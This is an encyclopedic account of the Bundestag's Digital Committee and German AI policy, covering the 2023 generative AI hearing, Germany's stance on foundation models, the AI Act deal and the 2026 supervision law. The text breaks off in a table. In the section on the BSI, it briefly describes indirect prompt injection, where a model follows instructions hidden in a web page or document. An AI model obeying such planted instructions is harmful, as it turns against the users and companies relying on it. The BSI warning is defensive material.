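# The Bundestag Digital Committee and German AI regulation

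## What the Digital Committee is and what it can do

The Digital Committee is a standing committee of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of the German federal parliament. Since December 2021 it has led the Bundestag's work on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. In 2025 its name changed from Ausschuss für Digitales to Ausschuss für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation). It has about thirty members and meets largely behind closed doors. It cannot pass laws, but it prepares the full Bundestag's votes on bills such as the KI-MIG, the German law of July 2026 that names the authorities for the AI Act. It also questions the government about rules that ministers negotiate in Brussels.

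### Seats, bills and hearings

The Bundestag refers bills to committees, whose members examine them and recommend how the full chamber should vote. The chamber itself rarely works through a bill line by line. According to *Die Arbeit der Bundestagsausschüsse*, a guide by the parliament's administration, the chamber referred more than 5,000 items to its committees between 2017 and 2021, almost 800 of them bills. The committees took up another 4,500 topics on their own initiative.

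Under the Bundestag's current Rules of Procedure, in force since November 2025, each parliamentary group (the members of one party, or of the sister parties CDU and CSU together) receives committee seats in proportion to its size and chooses who fills them. Members of the Bundestag who belong to no group get an advisory seat, so they can speak and propose motions but not vote. The rules are published in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Bekanntmachung der Neufassung der Geschäftsordnung des Deutschen Bundestages* (2025).

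The membership lists in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025) give these numbers of full members:

| Parliamentary group | May 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 10 | 6 |
| CDU/CSU | 9 | 10 |
| Greens | 5 | 4 |
| FDP | 4 | – |
| AfD | 4 | 7 |
| The Left | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 30 |
| Of these, governing coalition | 19 (SPD, Greens, FDP) | 16 (CDU/CSU, SPD) |

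In 2023 there was also one non-attached member, Joana Cotar, formerly of the AfD.

Committee seats are divided in proportion to the parties' strength in the Bundestag, so the governing parties normally win committee votes too. The exception in these years was the end of the 20th Bundestag, after the FDP left the government in November 2024 and the SPD and Greens no longer had a majority. In the present committee, the coalition has a two-vote margin. One member changing sides would produce a tie, though German coalition partners routinely commit to voting together.

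When the Bundestag refers a bill to several committees, one becomes the lead committee and the others advise it. Only the lead committee reports to the full chamber. Its report has to contain a recommendation with reasons, the view of the minority and the opinions of the advisory committees. The political scientist Andreas Wimmel points out in *Die Ausschüsse des Bundestages in der Euro-Krise* that the recommendation may include amendments, which committee members adopt by simple majority. This is the strongest tool a committee has. If the coalition's members agree to rewrite a clause of a government bill, the chamber votes on the rewritten clause. An advisory committee can ask for the same change, but the lead committee can ignore it.

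At a public hearing, invited experts make statements and answer questions from each group. A quarter of the lead committee's members can force a hearing on a referred bill, even if the majority objects. In 2023 that took nine members, which was the number CDU/CSU had. Today it takes eight. The AfD has seven, and the Greens and the Left have seven between them, so the opposition can use this right only if the AfD joins with the Greens or the Left, both of which refuse to cooperate with it. The majority can also call hearings. The committee scheduled one on the bill implementing the AI Act for 23 March 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *1. Änderungsmitteilung* (2026). When there is no bill, as with the 2023 hearing on generative AI, only the majority can call a hearing.

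The parliamentary groups choose the experts in proportion to their strength, and the experts don't have to prove they are qualified. So the balance of opinion at a hearing reflects the balance of seats at least as much as the balance of opinion among specialists. The committee publishes which group nominated each expert, and experts must disclose any financial interests in the subject. Ordinary federal and state officials may not normally appear as experts, but judges, academics and officials whose independence is established by law may. If a bill substantially affects the processing of personal data, a quarter of the committee's members can insist that the federal data protection commissioner be given a chance to take part.

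### Questions without a bill, and the limits in Brussels

Committees can also take up any question in their field on their own initiative (*Selbstbefassung*) and demand that a minister attend. Much of the Digital Committee's contact with the government takes this form. For example, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger answered questions in public session on 14 January 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung*, 2026).

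The sitting of 12 November 2025 gives an idea of what members gain from questioning the government. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister, spoke for five minutes about a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty, then took questions group by group. Ruben Rupp of the AfD asked whether the government still thought the AI Act was right or had sympathy for the American approach. Jarzombek replied that the government wanted the Act to be less bureaucratic, but that he was convinced AI should not run entirely uncontrolled. He said people had to be sure they could ride the dragon they were building. The exchange put the government's position on the record and let the opposition raise a subject of its own choosing. But items of this kind generally end without a vote, and Jarzombek's answer committed the government to very little.

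The committee's private work is harder to follow. Its sittings are non-public unless it decides otherwise, and the minutes of a non-public sitting can appear up to a year later. If a member persuades a ministry to drop a clause in one of these sittings, outsiders may never learn of it.

Ministers and their officials, not the Digital Committee, represent Germany in the Council, which negotiates EU regulations with the European Parliament. The Basic Law, the German constitution, obliges the government to inform the Bundestag early and to take its opinions into account. A separate statute makes these opinions the basis for Germany's negotiating position, though the government may depart from them for important reasons of foreign or European policy. The Bundestag adopts opinions by majority, which means with the votes of the parties whose ministers are negotiating.

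Timing can be a problem too. In February 2022 the committee had an advisory role on a new EU product safety regulation, with the Economic Affairs Committee in the lead. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 5. Sitzung* lists the end of the period for objecting that the EU was overstepping its powers as 22 November 2021, a date before the Digital Committee existed.

The committee was better placed on the AI Act. Tabea Rößner, its chair at the time, told the May 2023 hearing that the committee had the lead on the subject and had already discussed many details. She said it would soon receive a government report on the negotiations and invite someone from the European Commission. Having the lead on an EU proposal therefore meant being the first to ask questions about a text that others would decide.

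### From the Digital Agenda to state modernisation

In 2013 a Bundestag inquiry into the internet and digital society recommended, by consensus, a standing committee for internet policy. The chamber created the Digital Committee's predecessor, the Digital Agenda committee, in February 2014, with 16 members and Jens Koeppen (CDU/CSU) as chair. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Der Ausschuss Digitale Agenda* (2017), its role on bills and motions was usually advisory, because digital questions overlapped with other committees' fields. It held 22 public hearings in its first term, including one on artificial intelligence and robotics on 22 March 2017.

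The government's programme was also called the Digital Agenda, and the committee had no part in writing it. According to a complaint in a 2014 Bundestag paper, ministers had left the committee out despite repeated requests, and drafts had reached interested people only through leaks. Three ministers then presented the finished programme together.

The committee gained somewhat more formal standing in its second term, from 2017 to 2021, when the chamber gave it the lead on four items. It grew to 21 members under two FDP chairs, Jimmy Schulz and, after his death in 2019, Manuel Höferlin. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021) lists the four items. All were strategy papers, three from the German government and one from the European Commission, so the committee had no bill to amend. It closed all four on 19 May 2021 by taking note of them, the oldest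 of which had been waiting since February 2019.

After the 2021 election, all six parliamentary groups jointly proposed setting up 25 standing committees. The new Digital Committee, with 34 members, is listed last in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2021). Rößner, a Green member with a background in media policy, became its chair. A chair prepares and runs the meetings but depends on the will of the majority and cannot use the post to veto decisions.

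The 21st Bundestag kept the committee, shrank it to 30 members and widened its remit. Hansjörg Durz (CSU), formerly deputy chair of the Digital Agenda committee, took over from Rößner as chair, and the committee first sat on 22 May 2025. The Deutscher Bundestag's web page *Ausschuss für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025) now lists digital administration, cutting bureaucracy and the regulated use of AI among the committee's subjects, alongside digital policy. Within five weeks the committee had received both Wildberger and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president.

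### Which ministry was responsible for AI

Most Bundestag committees each correspond to one ministry. The Digital Committee of 2021 and the Transport Committee each covered part of the Ministry for Digital and Transport. That ministry led the government's general digital strategy, but in an answer printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (2022), the government called digitalisation a cross-cutting matter that affects every department.

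Responsibility for AI, for example, was split among several ministries. The economy and justice ministries jointly led Germany's work on the AI Act. The research ministry funded AI research and had a large part in the national AI strategy, while the interior ministry dealt with police use and IT security. At the May 2023 hearing, Rößner welcomed officials from the economy, justice and interior ministries by name but mentioned none from the digital and transport ministry. A committee member who wanted to know the German position might therefore have to ask several ministries, which did not always agree.

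This weakened Germany in Brussels as well. When ministries cannot agree on a position, the German government abstains in the Council. This happens so often that diplomats call it the "German vote". Johannes Schätzl of the SPD told the committee in November 2025 that Germany had hardly played a role in European digital regulation, partly because it had no lead ministry. His party belonged to the government he was praising, but it had also led the previous one, so he was partly criticizing his own party.

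In May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Wildberger, a former business executive. The new ministry is the committee's counterpart in government and has nearly the same name. It took over digital policy and telecoms from the old Ministry for Digital and Transport, digital administration and federal IT from the interior ministry, and efforts to cut bureaucracy from the justice ministry. It also became responsible for the AI Act.

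Responsibility for digital policy is still divided among ministries, however. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, counted 212 digital projects in the government's programme and found that the new ministry was in charge of 59, the economy ministry of 30 and the interior ministry of 26. AI research stayed with the research ministry. When the committee dealt with the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2025, the accompanying government report came from the justice ministry, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 7. Sitzung*. The Digital Committee led on that item, and four other committees advised.

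### Two earlier commissions and the AI Act

German politicians had debated AI rules for some years before the Digital Committee existed. In June 2018 the Bundestag set up an Enquete Commission on AI, a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts write a report together. The Rules of Procedure suggest no more than nine experts, but this commission had 19, alongside 19 members of the Bundestag, and was chaired by Daniela Kolbe (SPD). Its non-binding report of autumn 2020 ran to about 800 pages. The commission made "human-centred" AI its guiding idea and recommended rules graded by risk, better access to data and more support for research and its use in business. Members from the opposition groups attached dissenting opinions to parts of the report.

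The Data Ethics Commission was the government's own panel of 16 experts, and it reported in October 2019. It proposed sorting algorithmic systems into a pyramid with five levels, according to how much harm they could do:

1. Negligible potential for harm: no special rules.
2. Some potential: transparency duties, a published risk assessment and checks after the fact.
3. Regular or significant potential: in addition, measures such as official approval before use.
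4. Serious potential: in addition, measures such as continuous supervision, for example through a live data link to the authority.
5. Untenable potential: a complete or partial ban.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system, ensure data quality and make human oversight possible. Transparency duties apply to some other uses, so that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining systems face hardly any new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can be put to many uses, with extra duties for the most powerful.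 The European Commission enforces these rules itself, while member states handle most other enforcement. They name the market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order corrections or impose fines, and they set the detailed penalties. They must also provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, and decide whether their police may use real-time facial recognition within the Act's narrow exceptions.

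People usually describe the Act as having four tiers and the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid as having five, but the more important difference is in how they treat the middle tiers. The German experts wanted duties to increase in steps, up to prior approval and then live supervision by the state. The Act has one set of requirements for all high-risk systems, and the providers of many of these systems check their own compliance before going to market. The Act also relies largely on lists of uses, whereas the pyramid called for judging the harm that a particular system could cause. The pyramid covered algorithmic systems of every kind, including simple ones that fall outside the Act, but it had no separate place for general-purpose models, which were hardly a political subject in 2019.

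## The 2023 hearing on generative AI and Germany's position on foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year and a half after the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. The Commission's draft did not deal with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By spring 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add duties for the foundation models on which such systems are built. Much of the debate in Berlin was about whether the law should regulate the models themselves or how they are used.

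### The run-up

The Bundestag's education and research committee was the first to take up the subject, holding a public discussion of ChatGPT on 26 April 2023. The discussion was based on a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), a scientific unit that advises the Bundestag. In the paper, Steffen Albrecht of the TAB explained how language models generate text by predicting likely continuations, why the result can be fluent and wrong, and what this might mean for work, schools and research. At the session, Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, called for an AI task force that would train teachers first and reach students through them.

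The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, had concluded in its March opinion *Mensch und Maschine* that AI should widen people's scope for action and must not replace human responsibility.

### What the experts proposed

The Digital Committee held its own hearing on 24 May 2023. It had sent the experts 18 questions in advance, which are listed in the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023). One was whether all general-purpose generative AI should count as high-risk. Another was where to draw the line before regulation turned artificial intelligence into "artificial ideology".

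Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known developer of language models, argued against imposing duties on model developers. He compared the draft Act to a law that would hold computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters written on their machines. He said his customers included some of Europe's largest companies, and he could neither foresee nor control what they did with his models. But he did accept a duty of transparency, which he said customers needed if they were to take responsibility, and he complained that American providers disclosed less and less about their models.

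Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, disagreed that the risks were unforeseeable. She pointed out that OpenAI had itself described the risks of GPT-4 quite well. A model that makes things up is a bad choice for medical diagnosis, she said, as a biased one is for recruitment. She wanted to treat such models as high-risk and have outsiders assess high-risk systems. If it were impossible to build a car with brakes, she said, people would give up the car. Her examples show that developers can foresee some kinds of harm. They don't establish how much of the work the developer should do, because "do not use this for diagnosis" is a rule about use.

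Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford gave a better reason for regulating the model itself, which she compared to clay. The supplier must make sure the clay isn't toxic, the potter decides whether to make a vase or an ashtray, and the buyer can put flowers in the vase or throw it at someone's head. Bias and data protection problems are already in the model, and every product built on it inherits them. Wachter wanted model developers, companies that build products on the models, and users each to be liable for what they can influence.

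Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, proposed rules at three levels:

1. All models would meet a few minimum standards, for example on training data and the moderation of harmful content.
2. Most duties, including risk management, would apply to high-risk uses, because nobody can work through a million possible uses in advance.
3. Companies along the chain would have rights to information from one another, because normally none of them knows enough to comply alone.

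Hacker also worried that strict rules could leave the market to Google and Microsoft, because some compliance costs are the same for a company of any size.

Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam thought a check before release would never be enough, since millions of people use these models in ways no one planned. She wanted providers to keep monitoring risks after release and to give independent auditors and researchers access. She also pointed out that providers' terms of use in practice regulate customers more than the Act does. These terms can forbid reverse engineering, make customers responsible for the accuracy of the output, or let the provider end a service without notice. Helberger wanted lawmakers to examine whether such terms are fair.

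Rasmus Rothe, chair of the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, objected to writing detailed rules into law. He argued that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had produced three completely different approaches to generative AI, and that even researchers didn't know what the technology would be able to do in 18 months. He suggested private certification, a "TÜV for AI" named after Germany's vehicle inspectors, and expert review for especially sensitive uses. He also wanted precise mathematical measures of fairness. His system might well adapt faster than legislation, but someone would still have to choose the measure of fairness, and under his proposal that might be a private body.

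The committee had also invited two federal officials. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, had asked ChatGPT for his own CV, and it described him as a lawyer instead of a computer scientist. He said the error was merely ridiculous in his case, but that such an error would matter if an employer, a landlord or an insurer relied on it. He welcomed clearer liability, because data protection law places all the responsibility on the last company in the chain. He also offered his authority's help with supervising AI, an offer that later became part of a long dispute.

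Gerhard Schabhüser was vice-president of the BSI, the federal office for IT security, which had published a paper on the opportunities and risks of large language models earlier that month. He agreed with Hacker that a few rules should apply to everyone and most should apply only to particular uses. He also said that two years had been wasted on standards and test methods. In July the BSI warned about indirect prompt injection, in which a language model reads a web page or document and follows instructions an attacker has hidden in it. The weakness is in the model, but it becomes dangerous when a company connects the model to emails or other software, so it doesn't clearly support either regulating models or regulating uses.

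### What the parliamentary groups asked

The nominations in the table come from the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). Rößner, as chair, proposed Hacker. The questions are in the Bundestag's published minutes.

| Parliamentary group | Experts it nominated | Main subjects of its questions |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | Kellermann, Wachter | Training data, labels for AI content, workers' skills, conditions for people who sort training data |
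| CDU/CSU | Andrulis, Weßels | Changes to the draft Act, Europe's competitiveness, whether to start the law afresh |
| Greens | Helberger | Stricter duties for large providers, disinformation, copyright, emissions |
| FDP | Rothe | Investment, compliance costs, whether to wait for the G7 |
| AfD | None | State support for German companies, open source, education |
| The Left | Muller | Official checks before release, AI in security agencies, IT security |

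Every group that had nominated an expert put its first question to one of its own nominees. Parsa Marvi of the SPD asked Wachter what information developers should disclose, while Ronja Kemmer of the CDU asked Andrulis what was wrong with the draft. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what the parties wanted than of how well their ideas withstood criticism.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked Hacker whether the EU should slow down and regulate AI with the other G7 countries. Hacker favoured coordinating the new risk management rules with the G7 and thought there was time to do so before the AI Act was finished, but he pointed out that data protection and anti-discrimination law already applied. Funke-Kaiser also asked what compliance would cost. Rothe couldn't say, because the requirements kept changing.

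Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether authorities should check high-risk systems and foundation models before release, as OpenAI's chief executive had suggested in the US Senate. She also said the government had admitted using more than 100 AI systems in 13 ministries and their agencies, but had refused to give her any information about police and intelligence uses, even in classified form.

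The governing coalition was divided. The SPD and the Greens mostly asked how to make rules for models work, while the FDP's questions on regulation were closer to those of the CDU/CSU, the main opposition group.

### The German-French-Italian paper

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 and began final negotiations with the Council and the Commission. By autumn the negotiators were discussing two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful foundation models. Germany, France and Italy resisted this approach. Together they had nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more state to block the Act in the Council.

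The committee questioned the government about Germany's position on foundation models on 15 November 2023. Reinhard Brandl of the CSU said he had learned from the press that Germany had joined France in opposing stricter rules. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, replied that Germany wanted to separate the development of models from their use, with transparency rules for development and the core of the AI Act applying to use. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she told members that everyone agreed transparency rules were needed. She didn't mention leaving them to self-regulation.

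A few days later the joint position became public in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), which was based on a copy of the paper. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, purpose and limits. The card might also give the number of parameters and the results of tests for bias and security. An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem. The governments also opposed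 a two-tier approach, without explaining why.

The economy ministry, under the Green politician Robert Habeck, led the negotiations on the Act jointly with the FDP-run justice ministry. Habeck's ministry thus defended a position much closer to that of Andrulis, the CDU/CSU's expert, than to that of Helberger, the Greens' expert. Franziska Brantner, a junior minister under Habeck, later told the committee that the joint initiative had started at a meeting of the three countries' economy ministers in Rome. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry added that the whole government had agreed the text. Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport, had also said repeatedly that the law should regulate uses and leave the technology alone, and he had proposed a code of conduct for AI developers at a G7 meeting, but his ministry did not lead the negotiations.

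Critics suspected that Germany was protecting Aleph Alpha and that France was protecting its own start-up, Mistral. The non-attached member Joana Cotar raised this with the government on 15 November, citing the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the British government had just chosen to chair an international panel on AI risks. Christmann answered that Germany wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, without clearly denying the suspicion. Aleph Alpha had announced more than $500 million in funding that same month, and Andrulis had asked the committee for much the same policy in May. However, the FDP and much of the digital industry also opposed strict rules for models, so it is hard to tell how much the company influenced the decision.

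The more substantial criticism was that self-regulation would leave the companies using a model to deal with faults only its developer could fix. The governments' proposal partly answered this, since model cards would give these companies information and the possibility of later sanctions would put some pressure on developers. But a developer could disclose in a model card that its model was biased without anyone having to correct it. A two-tier system would have reserved the heaviest duties for the largest models, so the fear that paperwork would overwhelm small developers, though reasonable, was a poor argument against it.

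### The compromise and Germany's assent

The deal that negotiators reached on the night of 8 December 2023 set two tiers of obligations. In its final form, the Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetical steps. Providers of these models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Aleph Alpha's models at the time were well below the threshold.

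Five days after the deal, Marvi asked the government whether computing power was the right measure, given the trend towards smaller models. Brantner said other criteria, such as the number of users, could count too. The final Act allows this, as the Commission can also place a model below the computing threshold in the stricter tier.

At the same session, Brandl asked who had written the joint paper, and Brantner replied, "France, Germany and Italy." Brandl said little of it seemed to have survived, but Brantner insisted it had made a noticeable difference (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). Brantner's claim has some support. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the documentation duties resemble model cards. But the three governments lost on the two tiers and on sanctions. Since August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply,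 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

German reactions were mixed. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU called the deal the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed some facial recognition and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. Bitkom (2023) complained that the rules on generative AI went too far, but Rothe's association, the KI Bundesverband, welcomed the agreement in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty.

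The German government had still not committed. Wissing told the committee on 13 December that he would examine the written text before judging it, and his ministry withheld its agreement until the end of January. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024) said it was surprised that German approval was in doubt. It had criticisms, especially of the definition of AI, but warned that the law's failure might do more damage. With European elections due in June and a new Commission to follow, companies could face months of uncertainty. An abstention, Germany's usual way of avoiding a position, would have counted as a vote against.

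The government announced its agreement a few days later, and on 2 February 2024 all 27 member states approved the text. Marvi and Zorn (2024), the SPD's two committee members responsible for the Act, said in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* that they were relieved. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest model developers and concentrated on helping companies and authorities use AI.

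### What the committee contributed

The committee had two chances in November 2023 to recommend that the Bundestag take a position during the negotiations. Its agenda for 8 November included a motion from the Left (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung*, 2023). The same day, it recommended rejecting motion 20/7419, which the chamber had referred to it in July (rapporteurs Marvi, Kemmer and colleagues, 2023).

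A week later the committee considered a CDU/CSU motion with detailed demands for the negotiations. The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left voted against it, and the AfD abstained. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP thought much of the motion was sensible but said it neglected civil rights. Armand Zorn said the SPD would rather influence the talks through the government. It may have done so, but outsiders would find little record of it. The committee's written report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), is dated 27 November, less than two weeks before the deal.

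The three-country paper appeared on the agenda as a separate item on 13 December, after the negotiators had finished, so members could ask who had written it but could no longer change it.

There is also no visible sign that the May hearing influenced the Act. Hacker's proposals come closest, but they had reached the European Parliament before the hearing. He told the committee that parts of a working paper he had published in January were already in the Parliament's draft, and disclosed that he had advised the Parliament. The committee did make ministries explain themselves in public. Without its questions there would be no record of Christmann's milder description of the German position, or of Brantner's defence of the paper.

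### Personal data and copyright

Other bodies dealt with two of the problems raised at the hearing. One was the handling of personal data in language models, as in the case of Kelber's invented CV. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the authorities of several Länder, including Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, sent OpenAI long lists of questions, asking, for example, where the training data came from and how people could have false statements about themselves corrected. The Länder authorities could act because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. In February 2024 its Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users, and the Irish authority became the lead supervisor.

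In May 2024, a joint task force of European data protection authorities concluded in preliminary findings that OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to pass its data protection duties on to users. This was close to Helberger's point about unfair terms. In July, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not itself store personal data, and that data protection law therefore applies mainly to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's authorities, was more cautious, deciding in December 2024 that authorities must examine case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

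On copyright, Rößner and the Left's Petra Sitte had asked about the right to object to text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. EU law generally allows such mining unless the rights holder objects, and for online content the objection must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a broader exception. Hacker told the committee that there was no standard for objecting, so developers often couldn't tell whether a rights holder had done so.

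The photographer Robert Kneschke took this question to court. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, was compiling a huge dataset for AI training and had downloaded one of his pictures to check whether it matched its description. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. The city's Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception also applied, because the photo agency's reservation was written in ordinary English and was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

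GEMA v. OpenAI concerned the model itself, whereas the Kneschke case concerned data collection before any training. GEMA, the German music rights society, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour in November 2025. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, that memorising them was a form of copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the output. When the court delivered the judgment, OpenAI could still appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

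## Who supervises AI in Germany: the hearings of 2024 and 2026 and the resulting law

The AI Act required member states to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025. Germany did so almost a year late, in the KI-MIG of July 2026, after a long argument over how to divide the work among the Bundesnetzagentur, the data protection authorities and the Länder.

### The rival claims

The Bundesnetzagentur was the obvious candidate for anyone who wanted companies to deal with a single authority. Besides regulating telecoms and energy networks, it had experience with product rules from checking radio equipment, and with digital companies from supervising online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2024.

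The data protection authorities argued that many AI systems process personal data, so they would have to examine these systems anyway. They are also independent of ministers, as EU law requires. Kelber had offered his authority's help in 2023, and in May 2024 the Data Protection Conference (DSK) asked for its members to supervise AI. It could cite Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which requires data protection authorities, or others that meet the same conditions, including independence, to supervise high-risk AI used by police, migration authorities or courts.

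The Länder run most of Germany's police, schools and courts, and they objected to a federal agency controlling how these bodies use AI.

### The hearing of 15 May 2024

The committee held its first hearing on the subject six days before the Council's final vote on the Act. It heard eight experts and Kilian Groß of the European Commission. Nobody from the Bundesnetzagentur or a data protection authority was on the panel.

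Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association said young companies accepted the need for supervision. She feared that having several authorities would lead to conflicting signals and slower decisions, and she wanted Germany to add as little national law as possible. She also said that whoever supervised AI would need the right resources.

Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv wanted one authority to stay in charge of a complaint from beginning to end, to spare people "Behörden-Ping-Pong" (being sent back and forth between offices). She also asked for an independent advisory council on AI and for consumer groups to be involved in investigations that affect consumers' rights.

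Lajla Fetic, a specialist in AI governance, urged members to set up an authority that same year. She said it should be independent, ideally with its own budget, and have staff who understood fundamental rights as well as IT (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). This would cost millions from the start.

Some experts proposed the Bundesnetzagentur as supervisor (Insight EU, 2024). The European Commission told the committee in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024) that member states were largely free to organise supervision as they wished, and it raised no general objection to any particular model.

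### How Germany missed the deadline

The hearing came early enough to influence a law, but the governing coalition broke up in November 2024. Its economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) had worked on a draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, which never became a cabinet bill. The new digital ministry produced its own draft in September 2025, after the deadline had passed.

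The change of government explains much of the delay, but the September draft also had a constitutional problem because it put Land bodies under the Bundesnetzagentur's supervision. Hamburg replied that the Basic Law generally leaves administration to the Länder. The ministry had relied on the federal power to regulate the economy, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that a police force using AI for its own work isn't taking part in any market.

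Hamburg wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to have a larger role in supervising most products. The draft left AI in machines and toys, for example, to the authorities that already check those products, many of which belong to the Länder. Hamburg feared that these authorities would compete for the same few AI specialists. The ministry wanted to centralise supervision of public bodies and divide supervision of products among many authorities, while Hamburg wanted roughly the opposite.

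The ministry made a concession to the Länder on the supervision of public bodies. The cabinet's bill, adopted on 11 February 2026 according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, let each Land choose who supervises its own authorities. The Länder had therefore obtained the most important change to the law before the Bundestag received the bill.

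### The hearing of 23 March 2026 and the Bundesrat's reply

The government declared the bill especially urgent, which allowed it to send the text to the Bundestag before the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, had commented. The Bundestag held the first reading on 20 March, and the Digital Committee, the lead committee for the bill, held its hearing three days later.

This time the authorities themselves took part. Klaus Müller spoke for the Bundesnetzagentur, Claudia Plattner for the IT security office BSI and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Kelber's successor, for the federal data protection authority. Fetic, Deggendorf AI professor Patrick Glauner and Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband returned from the 2024 hearing. The vzbv, Bitkom and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also sent experts, and Jonas Botta came from a research institute for public administration.

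The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists these ten people but refers readers to a video for what they said. Some positions were already public. In a February statement, the KI Bundesverband (2026) had welcomed the planned coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur as a clear contact for start-ups and smaller companies, but asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy.

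Four days after the hearing, the Bundesrat complained that supervision would now be too fragmented. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well, and the Länder to be able to hand over supervision of their own bodies by treaty. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because Hamburg had also favoured central supervision in the long run, provided that a treaty or a constitutional amendment made it lawful.

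The Bundesrat gave tax software as an example. The Länder share the work of developing it, with one Land writing a program for all the others. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment made in the Land that developed the program should count everywhere.

The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) promised to examine the treaty and tax proposals, but the law includes neither. The government refused to centralise product supervision, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of AI in a medical device separately from the device. It also said the Bundesnetzagentur could not take binding decisions for a Land authority, because the constitution forbids mixing federal and Land administration.

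The government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about the cost of the law. The government estimated that the Länder and their municipalities would pay €33.1 million a year, plus €28,000 once at the start. The Bundesrat called the €28,000 unrealistic, since the Länder would have to build new supervisory structures. The government replied that it had questioned Länder responsible for 76.5% of the market surveillance done at that level and extrapolated from their answers. But experience with checking products is a poor basis for estimating the cost of supervising police forces and schools. The government also refused to compensate the Länder, because under the Basic Law each level of government normally pays for its own tasks.

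### Who supervises what

The law appeared in the official gazette on 28 July 2026. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the law names someone else, which it often does. The answer depends on who uses a system as well as what the system does:

| AI system | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
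| CV-screening tool at a private company | Bundesnetzagentur | No special rule applies |
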